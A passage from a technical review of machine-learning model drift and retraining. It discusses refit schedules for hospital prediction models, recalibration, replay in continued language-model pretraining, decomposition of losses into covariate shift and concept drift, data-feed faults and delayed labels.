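| Month | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Two months | 0.841 | 2.88 |
| Three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Six months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Year | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Two years | 0.831 | 3.94 |
| Three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Fortnightly and monthly refits did not differ significantly from weekly ones, and the gap of 0.16 beds between weekly and monthly is too small to matter to a ward manager. Bed error was significantly worse when refits were two months or more apart, but it did not always rise with the interval. Refitting every three months had a higher mean error than refitting every six, but a lower median (2.48 against 2.55), so a few very bad weeks produced the reversal. When there are so few refits, as in the two-year and three-year schedules, their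 dates matter as much as the interval between them. The three-year schedule matched the weekly one on AUROC, probably because its only refit would have fallen in mid-2022, a few months after the change. Two-yearly refits would have fallen in mid-2021 and mid-2023, so during the wave the model would have been trained only on data from before it.

In this case, a full refit took about five minutes on four high-end graphics processors, so refitting monthly instead of weekly would save only a little over three hours of machine time a year.

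Williams and colleagues define the bed errors as errors on single days, but the figures look too small for that. The weekly model's Brier score, the mean squared error of its probabilities, was 0.113. With 187 visits a day and independent outcomes, even a perfectly calibrated model with that score would miss by more than three beds on a typical day by chance alone. The published figures probably average several days together, so that misses in opposite directions cancel. If so, they measure the model's consistent error, which is the kind drift causes, and understate the error on any one day.

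The same group got a less complete recovery in a similar simulation at a general hospital in the Perth area. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a tree-based model on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it quarter by quarter on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The frozen model's bed error averaged 7.42 over the six years. Refitting every six months reduced it by 46%, to 4.02, and refitting every quarter reduced it by 40%, to 4.48. The confidence intervals for the two schedules overlap widely, and a separate analysis of the quarters in which only one of the two models had just been refitted found no difference between them.

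A model's launch score can be a poor standard for judging its later performance, as AUROC at this hospital shows. The frozen model scored 0.860 on its training period and averaged 0.875 afterwards, so it had not declined since launch. But the refitted models averaged 0.892 and 0.893. Admissions had become easier to predict, and the frozen model achieved only about half of the improvement that the refitted models did.

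The bed error kept rising over the six years despite the refits. Williams and colleagues point out that each refit used all the data since 2016, so a recent change made up only a small part of the training set. The hospital's admission rate supports this explanation, as it was about 29.8% for 2016 to 2022 overall and then jumped to 32.5% in 2023, when there were 213 visits a day. A model that kept predicting the 2016 to 2022 rate would underestimate demand by almost six beds a day. The children's hospital simulation used a rolling window, and its bed error did not rise. But the two simulations also differ in their patients, models and refitting frequency, so the window is only one possible reason for the better result.

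### How much past data to keep

Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, compared, on the same datasets, retraining on a sliding window with retraining on the full history. They predicted hard-disk failures from a year of records at the storage company Backblaze, and failed computing jobs from two months of records at Alibaba and 29 days at Google. They trained a random forest on the first half of each dataset, then refitted it every month, week or day through the second half.

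The sliding window and full history differed little in AUROC. They tied on the disks, the sliding window was 1% better on the Alibaba jobs, and full history was at most 1.5% better on the Google jobs. Google's dataset was the shortest, so the model may have needed more examples. Refitting itself mattered more, since a model that was never refitted scored at least 4% below the refitted ones on the Alibaba jobs.

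With refits at fixed intervals, the sliding window used up to about 25% less energy than full history because its training set stopped growing. The absolute savings were tiny. On the Google data, full history used at most 222 extra kilojoules over two weeks, enough to run a laptop for about an hour. The saving starts to matter for a company that refits thousands of models, or very large ones. Full history was also never more than about twice as long as the window in these tests, so they are weak evidence about archives that go back a decade.

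### Recalibration without a refit

In both hospital simulations the probabilities drifted further than the ranking, which suggests that recalibration might be enough. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tested it on 1.74 million operations at hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained random forests on the 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then followed them from 2014 to 2023. When a monitor detected a growing mismatch between predicted and observed risk, a statistical test determined whether to leave the model as it was, shift all its probabilities by a constant, or apply one of two more flexible corrections, none of which refitted the forests.

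Over ten years, the procedure recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Calibration held steady for mortality and pneumonia, but accuracy, the share of patients on the correct side of a risk threshold, did not return to its initial level. For readmission, both calibration and accuracy returned to their initial levels or better.

A possible reason is that the readmission rate fell from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023, while deaths and pneumonia stayed near 1% and 2%. If patients were otherwise unchanged, this is label shift, which recalibration is suited to correct. In that case, the odds of readmission fall by about a quarter for everyone, and a patient whose score was 11% should now score 8.7%, just under the model's threshold of 8.8%. The recalibrated model therefore flags fewer patients, which raises accuracy almost automatically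 because more than nine in ten patients are never readmitted. But it also misses more readmissions, and sensitivity, the share of readmissions caught, dropped below its 2013 level. Part of the recovery in accuracy thus came from accepting more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms.

For the other two outcomes, the patients may have changed. Complicated high blood pressure rose from 5.9% of cases in 2013 to 10.5% in the following decade, and kidney failure rose from 11.5% to 14.6%. When more patients have a moderately raised risk, more of them exceed a fixed threshold even if every predicted probability is right, and most of them never develop the complication. Recalibration cannot change that, but refitting the model might, if newer data helped it better distinguish the patients who develop the complication from those who don't. The experiment did not include a refit.

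How much recalibration helped also varied between groups of patients. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. Recalibration improved it for both groups but did not close the gap. The accuracy gap between women and men had widened in all three frozen models. Recalibration returned it to roughly its original size for readmission, reduced it for mortality and did not change it for pneumonia. About nine in ten patients were men, so a correction fitted to all patients is fitted mostly to men. In the pneumonia model, recalibration improved calibration more for men than for women, and in later years the calibration gap between them was larger than in the frozen model.

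### A model with nothing to recover

Some models perform steadily for years, and updating them then makes little difference. In *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections*, Yuan, Luk and colleagues (2025) trained tree-based models on patients in Oxfordshire, England, from 2017 to 2021 to predict which of seven antibiotics would fail against a patient's infection. The models' AUROC on the 2022 cases ranged from 0.680 to 0.737. On the 2023 cases, they compared the original models with a full refit on 2017 to 2022 and an incremental update on the 2022 cases alone. All three performed about equally well, with little change from the year before.

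Resistance rates had barely changed, and the most useful input for most of the antibiotics was the time since the patient last carried a resistant strain, which probably means the same thing from year to year. The scores were weak for other reasons. The models had no record of antibiotics prescribed by family doctors, and some of the outcome may be random, since a patient can carry resistant and susceptible bacteria at once and either may cause the infection. Newer data of the same kind doesn't help with either problem.

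The comparison could have missed a small gain, because the 2022 test set had only about 700 infections and each AUROC had an uncertainty of ±0.04 to ±0.08. A refit took about a minute, so a hospital could easily run one anyway.

### Language models trained further on newer text

Retraining a large language model from scratch every month costs too much, so developers are interested in continued pretraining, which trains the existing model further on newer text. Like smaller incremental updates, it can cause catastrophic forgetting.

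Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TiC-LM* on 114 monthly snapshots of the web from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the first snapshot and then updated it on each later one. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, about one every two years, each on all the data available by then. They scored every model by its perplexity on text from each month, relative to a model trained from scratch on data up to July 2024.

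The updates differed in how much old text they mixed in, a technique called replay. One version trained only on the new month. Another took half its text from the new month and half from all the earlier months. A third gave every month so far an equal share, so that by the end less than 1% of each update was new. The table gives the average difference in perplexity from the July 2024 model, lower being better:

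| Test text | New month only | Half new, half old | Equal share per month | From scratch every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web, earlier months | +8.5% | +0.7% | +0.1% | −0.3% |
| General web, current month | −1.1% | +0.7% | +4.5% | +3.8% |
| Stack Overflow answers, current month | +4.6% | +6.7% | +9.1% | +5.8% |
| PyTorch documentation, current version | −0.2% | +3.3% | +12.6% | +5.9% |
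| Mathematics answers, current month | +3.0% | −0.8% | −2.5% | −2.8% |
| NumPy documentation, current version | +7.3% | +3.9% | +3.9% | +0.8% |

Training on new text alone kept the model most current but made it forget the most. Making half of the training text old removed nearly all of the forgetting and worsened results on the current month by less than two points. With a learning rate that shrank from one month to the next, the half-and-half mixture came within 0.1 points of the series of models trained from scratch on old text and did better than that series on current text (+1.6% against +3.8%). It also required processing 2.6 times fewer tokens, the word fragments such models train on.

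The updated model did better on current text partly because Li and colleagues compared it with older models. Their from-scratch models were up to two years old by the time they were replaced, whereas the updated model was never more than a month behind. When they gave the updated model only as many tokens as the latest from-scratch model had seen, it did worse than a from-scratch model of the same date. None of the methods made models age more slowly. For every method in the table, perplexity was 16% to 18% higher on text from after a model's last update.

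The right amount of old text to replay depends on the subject. PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, changes quickly, and web pages from before its release contain nothing about it, so replaying them takes training time away from useful text. NumPy, another library, dates from 1995, and much of the useful writing about it is in the earlier snapshots. A model updated only on new months got better at NumPy until 2016 and then worse until 2024. A single replay rate for the whole web therefore works badly for some subjects. Jain and Shenoy similarly found that photographs of different things go out of date at different speeds.

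Old text may need to make up much less than half of the training data to prevent forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes a recipe by Ibrahim and colleagues that combines a small store of old text with a temporary rise in the learning rate. It let models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters absorb new material with almost no loss on the old. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with biographies in which a model kept much of its earlier knowledge when old text made up only 10% of the new training data. Replaying one biography of every person led to noticeably less forgetting than replaying two biographies of half the people, although the amount of text was about the same.

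Newly collected web data provides some replay because it includes pages that were collected before. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six openly available models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on educational web pages collected after its original data ended. Only 30% to 40% of the addresses in those collections were new, and the rest were return visits to known pages. They then asked the models questions generated from daily news, and scored the answers so that each possible answer counted equally.

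Five of the six models improved on news from after the original cutoff, and the average gain was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters scored about 0.53 on news from before its cutoff and 0.484 on later news. Continued pretraining raised its score on later news to 0.540, which would recover the whole loss if the older and newer questions were equally hard. This estimate is rough, because repeating the same training run shifted the score by 0.015.

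Five of the six models also improved on news from before the cutoff, by 0.027 on average across all six. The general benefit of extra training on good text therefore probably accounts for more than half of the average gain on new events, with about 0.016 specific to the newer information. Models that had trained on less text before retraining tended to gain more. Each model's average score across thirteen tests of general ability changed by no more than 0.01, though one model lost 0.06 on a test of common sense.

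These averages combine corrected answers with newly wrong ones. On true-or-false questions about older news, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which gained the most, changed 26.0% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. Over 191 comparisons that covered different models, learning rates and training data, Öncel and colleagues found that a model lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one it gained. No setting produced large gains with almost no losses. Higher learning rates increased both gains and losses, and the net gain was largest at intermediate rates.

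## When fresh data cannot bring back the old accuracy

Before replacing a deployed model, a team can find out how much accuracy retraining would recover. It takes labelled examples from the current period, splits them at random into training and test sets, and fits a new model on the training set. Then it scores both models on the test set and compares the scores with the deployed model's accuracy at launch.

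Suppose a company's model sorts customer emails into complaints and other messages, which are equally common. It sorted 92% of emails correctly at launch and now sorts 81% correctly. A model trained on current emails gets 86%, so retraining would recover 5 of the 11 lost points, and 6 would stay lost. With 1,000 test emails, chance alone moves each of the current scores by about a point, so the 5-point gap between them is clear, but a 1-point gap would mean little.

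A random split suits this refit test because the test estimates how well a model could do on today's emails. A random split hides drift when a team uses it to predict future performance. The replacement model will work on next month's emails, so it will probably score a little below 86%.

The drift matrix of Holzinger and Colletti contains the same comparison for every pair of periods. For a model trained up to period i and used in a later period j,

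$$M_{ii} - M_{ij} = \underbrace{(M_{jj} - M_{ij})}_{\text{recoverable}} + \underbrace{(M_{ii} - M_{jj})}_{\text{not recovered by a refit}}$$

Their decay score averages the left side, so a large decay can mean either that models go out of date quickly or that later periods are harder for every model.

Accuracy works as a measure in the email example only because the two kinds of email stay equally common. Torabi, Riahi and colleagues (2023) fitted a new neural network for each of six COVID-19 waves in an Iranian province to predict from age and symptoms which patients would test positive (*Changes in symptoms and characteristics of COVID-19 patients across different variants*). The right-hand column, calculated from the test counts, gives the accuracy of predicting the more common result for every patient.

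| Wave | Accuracy of the fresh network | Accuracy of always giving the more common result |
|---|---|---|
| Initial strain | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| B.1.36 | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| B.1.1.413 | 59.6% | 51.3% |
| Alpha | 75.7% | 76.0% |
| Delta | 69.2% | 69.1% |
| Omicron | 62.5% | 59.6% |

In four of the waves the network did no better than the simple rule, and it beat the rule by the most in the wave with the lowest accuracy, so the fall from 81.7% to 59.6% does not by itself show that the task became much harder. When the share of each outcome changes, the refit test needs a measure that does not depend on that share, such as AUROC.

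### Too little data or a harder task

The fresh email model may score only 86% because the company has few current emails to train on. To check, the company can train another model on a random half of the training emails. The half must be random because dropping the older emails would change the data's age as well as its amount.

Suppose that the error above some floor shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, as the statistical error did in the window calculation. Halving the data then raises the error by 0.41 times the part that is due to limited data. If the model trained on half the emails scores 83%, 3 points below the model trained on all of them, limited data accounts for about 7 of the 14 points of error. With many more emails the model would reach about 93%, so none of the loss is permanent, and the company should wait for more labels or add older emails. If the half-data model scores 85.5%,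 limited data accounts for only about 1.2 points. Accuracy would then level off near 87%, leaving about 5 of the 11 points out of reach for this kind of model with these inputs.

The estimate from the flat curve is more reliable. If error instead falls in proportion to 1/r, as it can when few cases are ambiguous, the flat curve still levels off near 87%, but the steep one levels off at 89% instead of 93%. A half-point difference is within the noise of a 1,000-email test, so the company should average the results over several random halves and use a larger test set if it can. Before it concludes that the task has become harder, it should try a more flexible model, since the current model may be what limits accuracy.

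### Splitting the loss between inputs and outcomes

Several methods divide a drop in performance between covariate shift and concept drift. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, start from this identity:

$$\text{rise in average error} = \underbrace{\sum_x \big(p_{\text{new}}(x) - p_{\text{old}}(x)\big)\, e_{\text{old}}(x)}_{\text{covariate shift}} + \underbrace{\sum_x p_{\text{new}}(x)\, \big(e_{\text{new}}(x) - e_{\text{old}}(x)\big)}_{\text{concept drift}}$$

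Here p(x) is the share of cases with input x, and e(x) is the model's average error on those cases, each measured separately in the old and the new data. The covariate term applies the old error rates to the change in the mix of inputs. The concept term is the change in error rates, averaged over the new mix.

In the email example, suppose that long emails were always harder to sort and have become more common:

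| | Share at launch | Share now | Error at launch | Error now, deployed model | Error now, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short emails | 80% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Long emails | 20% | 50% | 20% | 33% | 23% |
| All emails | | | 8% | 19% | 14% |

With the old error rates and the new mix, the error would be 12.5%, so covariate shift accounts for 4.5 of the 11 lost points. The rise in error on long emails accounts for the other 6.5.

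The split depends on which change is calculated first. If the relation changes first, while long emails are still only 20% of the total, it lowers accuracy by 2.6 points, and the change in mix then lowers it by another 8.4. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) handles this with Shapley values, which average each change's contribution over all possible orders. Here that gives 6.45 points for the mix and 4.55 for the relation.

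The refit recovers 5 points, which matches none of these figures. It lowers the error on long emails, which make up half the mail, from 33% to 23%. Of the 6 points still lost, 4.5 come from the company receiving more of the emails that were hard from the start, and 1.5 from long emails becoming harder to sort even for a freshly trained model. In this case, refitting could recover most of the loss from concept drift but not the loss from covariate shift. The reverse can also happen, for instance when the new inputs are of a kind that the old data barely contained.

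The old data may contain hardly any examples like the new ones, which makes the old error rate on such inputs a guess. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) therefore measures concept drift only on cases that are common in both datasets. The method trains a classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones, and gives the most weight to cases that are hard to tell apart. The paper tests it on models that predict employment from census data. The shifts were between states or age groups instead of over time, but the results show how the diagnosis can guide the remedy.

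- A model trained in West Virginia without data on education was 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed much of the loss to a changed relation between inputs and outcome. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any training examples from Maryland.
- A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate on the general population. The loss came mainly from cases that the training data rarely contained, and fitting a model on more people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%.
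- When the training data contained all ages but too many young people, accuracy was 69%. Giving the older people in the same data more weight raised it to 80%, so the modellers had no need to collect anything.

They also examined a method meant to make a classifier of satellite images robust to change. It trains a network to produce similar internal features for images from before 2013 and images from 2016 onwards. This reduced the loss due to changed inputs but increased the loss due to a changed relation between features and labels. The network did no better on the later images than one trained normally.

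Retraining can also harm a subgroup while improving the overall score, so a company that checks only the overall score can miss the harm. Singh and colleagues trained a model on Nebraska census data to predict who has public health insurance, and its accuracy was 13.7% lower in Louisiana. Retraining for everyone raised AUROC from 0.692 to 0.730. Updating the model only for the group and variables that their tests had flagged raised it to 0.748, although the two confidence intervals overlap. In one subgroup, the model retrained for everyone had an AUROC of 0.418, which is worse than guessing, compared with 0.664 for the targeted update. The subgroup was small and these estimates are rough.

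Another approach tests whether knowing the outcome makes it easier to tell old examples from new ones. One classifier sees only the inputs, and a second also sees the outcome. If the second does better, the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. In *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, Oda (2026) compared ten measures of drift on 202 pairs of datasets. Only two, both designed to measure how much the outcome adds, separated concept drift from covariate shift perfectly. The simpler one, which compares each example with its nearest neighbours, failed once the data had 64 input dimensions, while the version based on classifiers still worked at 256.

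### When the inputs lose their signal

Sometimes the inputs become less predictive of the outcome, which raises the lowest error any model can reach. Hunter, Zola and colleagues (2024), in *Using SCENTinel® to predict SARS-CoV-2 infection*, gave a quick smell test to 1,979 people at COVID-19 testing clinics in Illinois and compared the results with laboratory tests. While the Delta variant was dominant, 32% of infected people failed the smell test, compared with 3% of uninfected people, so a failed test multiplied the odds of infection by about eleven. Under Omicron, 3% of both groups failed the test, so failing it was no longer evidence of infection.

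This happened because the disease changed. Early estimates were that about 67% of infected people lost their sense of smell, compared with about 20% for Omicron. The measured collapse is approximate, because only 123 infected people had a complete smell score and the test used a fixed pass mark. A new pass mark might have caught a few more Omicron cases, but most Omicron patients don't have the symptom the test detects.

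Retraining can help, however, when a relation reverses, because a new model can learn the new direction. In the data of Torabi and colleagues, a sore throat multiplied the odds of a positive test by 0.6 in the first wave and by 1.6 under Omicron. A model trained on first-wave data would treat a sore throat as evidence against infection, and refitting it on Omicron data would correct that.

The remedy for lost signal is new inputs, such as education for the model used in Maryland. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), concept drift is especially common in tabular data because important variables are missing. When a missing variable changes, the relationship between the visible inputs and the outcome changes too. In image recognition, people mostly agree on what a picture shows, so changes in the inputs are the more common problem.

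*Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* compares adding inputs with training on newer data for models that predict which callers will hang up. A staff reorganisation at the centre had led fewer callers to hang up. Models trained on basic inputs from before the reorganisation had an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.38 on the latest calls, so they ranked callers roughly in the wrong order. Adding operational measures to the same old calls raised the AUROC of one tree-based model to 0.715. Training that kind of model on calls from after the reorganisation, with the same added inputs, raised it to 0.77. Most of the improvement therefore came without newer data, but the result depends on the algorithm. A random forest trained on the old calls with the added inputs reached only 0.549.

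### A fraud detector that declined despite retraining

Ozechi describes a case in which retraining helped in every period but did not stop the decline. The model is the unsupervised detector whose F1 on card payments fell from 0.27 to 0.20. It is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and flags payments that end up alone after few splits. Ozechi trained one detector on the first 354,324 payments and froze it, then trained one on each of the four later windows of 59,054 payments, and scored all five on every window.

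The retrained detectors' F1 stayed 6.4% to 9.5% above the frozen detector's, but these are relative gains on low scores. In the last window, the best retrained detector scored 0.22 and the frozen one 0.20. Between the first window and the last, every detector's F1 fell by 24% to 30% and its average precision by 45% to 49%. Measured by the refit test, retraining recovered about 0.02 of the 0.07 that the frozen detector had lost.

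Even this advantage probably did not come from fresher data. The detector trained on the third window had the best F1 in both the first and last windows. In the first window, it beat the frozen detector, whose training data ended just before that window began. Something about the third window, or about training on a single short period, seems to have helped more than recency did.

Part of the decline is due to fraud becoming rarer, from 4.32% of payments in the first window to 3.75% in the last. If precision and recall were both 0.27 at the start, that change alone would lower F1 to about 0.255, a fifth of the fall.

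Ozechi attributes the decline to covariate shift because he found no sign of concept drift. One of the checks compared the two classifiers described above, which distinguished old payments from new ones with 68% to 70% accuracy whether or not they were given the fraud labels. This is weak evidence against concept drift, because only about 4% of payments are fraudulent. Even if the labels let a classifier date every fraudulent payment correctly, its overall accuracy would rise by little more than one point.

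The supervised classifier held steady on the same payments, so the inputs still contained the signal. The isolation forest could not use that signal because it looks for unusual payments, and frauds had presumably become less unusual compared with honest payments. Retraining on newer payments without labels does not solve that problem. A company in this position should switch to a model that learns from labels, if it has them.

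A retrained model does not lose accuracy any more slowly than the one it replaces. *DRIFT* (2026) tests detectors of the machine-generated web addresses that malware uses to contact its operators. Detectors trained on 2023 data started with low error rates but got much worse within one or two years, so yearly retraining brought only short-lived gains.

### When the latest period is a poor guide to the next

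A model fitted on the newest data can still be wrong if conditions change after the cut-off. In the Iranian data, the Delta wave ended on 9 January 2022 and the Omicron wave began the next day. A model fitted on all 16,286 patients from the Delta wave would have had the most recent data possible when Omicron began. It would have estimated that a loss of taste or smell multiplies the odds of infection by 2.6 and a cough by 1.65. In the Omicron wave, neither symptom predicted infection well enough for Torabi and colleagues to keep it in their regression model, and fever was associated with slightly lower odds of infection.

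The first refit after an abrupt change may also come too early. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a study of forecasts of computing capacity, describes a model whose first retraining after a change included too little new data for it to learn the new pattern. A model retrained every month did significantly better in that case. Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025), in *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, found a similar problem in a classifier that identifies internet services from encrypted traffic. Sometimes one refit kept it accurate for months, but after other changes it needed several in a row. They suggest that a single refit may learn an intermediate stage while the new pattern is still settling.

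Temporary disruptions create the opposite risk, that a refit model learns conditions that are about to end. Davis and colleagues cite a hospital's sepsis detection model whose alerts rose by 43% in the early months of the pandemic, which led the hospital to switch it off temporarily. Refitting the model on those months might have reduced the alerts, but it would have fitted the model to an unusual set of patients. Seasons cause the same problem on a smaller scale. A shop that refits its demand forecast in January on the previous three months trains it mostly on the run-up to Christmas.

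Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, tested whether the latest year is the best one to train on. They used data on 107,653 intensive care admissions in 15 public hospitals in Hong Kong between 2008 and 2019. They trained the same kind of tree-based model separately on each year from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten models on 2018.

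| Trained on | AUROC for deaths in 2018 | Average error in length of stay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.8516 | 2.719 days |
| 2013 | 0.8809 | not given |
| 2016 | not given | 2.619 days |
| 2017 | 0.8783 | 2.619 days |

For predicting deaths in 2018, the model trained on 2013 data did slightly better than the one trained on 2017 data. Zhao and colleagues infer that the 2013 patients were especially useful for training, but the AUROC gap of 0.0026 is too small to support that. AUROC varied by about 0.002 when they repeated their main experiment on different fifths of the whole dataset, and it should vary more with the far fewer patients in a single year. It is safer to conclude that the data lost almost none of its usefulness in four years, while data from 2008 was clearly worse. Predictions of length of stay improved more steadily with newer training data, perhaps because length of stay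 depends more on how hospitals manage their beds, but the total improvement from 2008 to 2017 was only a tenth of a day.

In such a case the hospital gains little by training on the latest year instead of an older one, and probably gains more by pooling several. The same kind of model had an AUROC of 0.907 when Zhao and colleagues trained it on four-fifths of all admissions. They tested it on patients from every year, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with the scores for 2018.

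### Rare and returning cases

A short training window can also remove cases that will matter again. The payments company's best window under slow drift was 6,300 payments. If a particular scam appears once in 10,000 payments, a window of that size contains 0.63 examples on average, and more than half of such windows contain none. An archive of 100,000 payments contains about ten. The short window is still best for average accuracy because missing every case of this scam lowers accuracy by only 0.01 points, even if each case is expensive. If a scam returns every December, any window shorter than a year will have dropped last December's examples by the time it returns.

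*Enactive Drift Regulation and the Emergence Machine* (2026) argues that retraining can erase what a model learned about conditions that later return, and that it relies on the false assumption that one model can suit every condition. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. A large enough model trained on both old and recent data can often handle both, as the language models trained with replayed old text did, so the objection applies mainly to retraining that discards old data.

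The company can check for this before it deploys a refit. In the drift matrix, the cells where the test period is earlier than the end of training show how well a newer model handles old cases. More simply, the company can keep a fixed test set of rare and old frauds and reject any replacement that does much worse on it than the current model. If the set is too small or lacks labels, the company can at least estimate how much the error on old cases would change. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a score for this, based on how much the old and new models' outputs differ and how far the data has moved. In experiments on simulated data and images, the score closely followed the actual change in error on the old data. It tracks only the size of the change, so a high score is a reason to look closer but does not prove that the replacement is worse.

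### Faults that look like drift

Accuracy may drop because of an error in the data feed, even when the world outside hasn't changed. Suppose a hospital laboratory starts reporting blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre, without telling the team that runs the risk model. A reading of 9 becomes 162, and the model's predictions go wrong overnight. If the team refits on that month's data, the model learns that readings around 160 are ordinary, and its accuracy returns. When an engineer later corrects the feed, the model treats an ordinary reading of 9 as dangerously low blood sugar and fails again.

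The refit test does not detect this kind of fault, because the held-out test data contains it too. Full recovery after a refit shows only that the model fits the data as the hospital records it. A broken feed that delivers blanks is even harder to notice afterwards, because the refitted model stops using that input and does not start again when the feed is repaired. It then misses good information without any visible failure.

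Singh and colleagues found a fault of this kind when they moved a model that predicts hospital readmissions from an academic hospital to one that serves poorer patients. Average accuracy fell by 6.1%, and the change in inputs lowered accuracy by 15.4% in a group covering 41.8% of patients. Their tests identified the number of emergency visits as an explanation for both covariate shift and concept drift. They regard this overlap as a sign that a variable's definition has changed, and the two hospitals had in fact extracted the visits differently. After Singh and colleagues corrected the extraction, covariate shift no longer caused a significant drop in any group.

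Some diagnostic procedures would misclassify such a fault. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), written for credit scorecards, checks whether a changed mix of borrowers explains the drop, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the rest to deterioration of the model itself. A changed unit or a miscoded field can therefore be mistaken for model deterioration, which would suggest retraining.

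Retraining is the right response if the change in the data is permanent. The traffic classifier of Soukup and colleagues collapsed in March 2022, and they traced the cause to changes in the network's monitoring equipment. Its F1 averaged 0.546 over the year without retraining, and 0.857 when they refitted it each time their monitor detected drift, 33 times in all. The new equipment stayed in place, so the refitted model had learned conditions that would last. They still warn against retraining without looking for the cause, partly because frequent refits can tie a model to features that keep changing. For example, the sizes of the first few data packets identified services well but shifted every few months, probably because websites renew their security certificates.

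Changes in labels are the hardest to detect because the inputs stay the same. Oda reports that the classifier-based method detected changes in annotation guidelines that no monitor of the inputs could find. In the email example, managers might tell staff to count every refund request as a complaint. If they intend to keep the new rule, the company should retrain and either relabel its older emails or drop them, because their labels follow the old rule. If the staff misunderstood the instruction, a retrained model will reproduce their mistake and still score well on test emails that contain it. The company can find out which happened by having its current staff relabel a sample of last year's emails and checking where the new labels differ from the old ones.

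## When true outcomes arrive late, rarely or from the model itself

Retraining needs outcomes as well as inputs, and the outcomes of the newest cases are usually not yet known. Customers report fraudulent card payments days or weeks after they happen. A lender learns of a default months after making the loan, and a hospital may wait years for a clinical outcome. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time between a decision and its outcome the blind period, and says that confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer. Some outcomes never arrive. The payments company can therefore retrain only on the latest data that has labels.

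### What a delay costs

The earlier window calculation assumed that the newest training example is brand new. With a label delay of L examples, the newest usable example is already L examples old, and a window of r examples reaches back to age L + r. Under a steady drift of Δ per example, the excess error from Mazzetto and Upfal's two terms becomes

$$f(r) = \frac{C}{\sqrt r} + \Delta r + \Delta L$$

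Because the new term does not depend on r, the best window is as long as before, and the excess error rises by ΔL whatever the retraining schedule. With 1,000 payments a day, C = 1 and Δ = 0.000001, the floor was 0.019. If fraud labels take 30 days, L is 30,000 and ΔL is 0.030, which raises the floor to 0.049. Moving from weekly to daily refits would reduce the average age by about three days and the error by about 0.003, the same gain as getting labels three days sooner. The time it takes to test and install a new model adds to the error in the same way.

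ΔL depends on the number of days, not the volume of payments. A processor with 100 payments a day has a Δ ten times larger, but it handles only 3,000 payments in 30 days, so its ΔL is also 0.030.

The formula describes drift that builds up steadily in one direction, but in practice even a short delay can lower accuracy much more than it predicts. Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, updated an image classifier on the same 39 million photographs that Jain and Shenoy used, with 128 new photographs at each step. The classifier picked the right region for 20.2% of new photographs with immediate labels, 15.8% with a delay of 10 steps, and 11.7% with a delay of 100 steps. About half of the loss at 100 steps therefore appeared within the first 1,280 photographs of delay, and the world can hardly have changed in that time. A more likely cause, which they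 also mention, is that photographs of the same category arrive in bursts, so the most recent labels help to guess the next ones. Fraud probably comes in bursts too, for example when a gang tests a batch of stolen cards, and labels that arrive the same day would then be far more useful than labels that arrive a week later.

Results on the yearbook portraits were closer to the formula's prediction. Delays of 10, 50 and 100 steps lowered accuracy by 5, 20.5 and 34 points, roughly in proportion to the delay. Men's appearance changed in the 1970s, and the classifier with the longest delay did not improve until it received labels from after the change. Extra computation recovered only part of the accuracy lost to delay.

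### When the delay depends on the outcome

A delay that is the same for every case makes the training data older but does not distort it. Fraud labels are harder to use, because a payment counts as legitimate until somebody complains. If customers report half of all frauds within a week and the rest over two months, payments from a week ago appear to contain only half their actual fraud. A model retrained on data that includes them will underestimate the odds of fraud for recent kinds of payment. The error is worst for a new scam, since all of its examples are recent.

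The company can avoid this by waiting until nearly all complaints are in, but this increases ΔL. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a study of payment risk, measured reporting delays for payments made in April and May 2026 using the labels available by October, and still could not include frauds that nobody had reported by then.

The same problem affects monitoring. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), an estimate of a model's accuracy is biased if the arrival of labels depends on the outcome or the model's decision. Otherwise, the estimate only lags behind.

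### Outcomes hidden by the model's own decisions

A lender finds out whether an applicant would repay only if it lends the money, so its next model trains only on approved applicants. Fraud teams create a similar problem when they investigate only the current model's alerts and treat every other payment as legitimate. This is usually called the selective labels problem.

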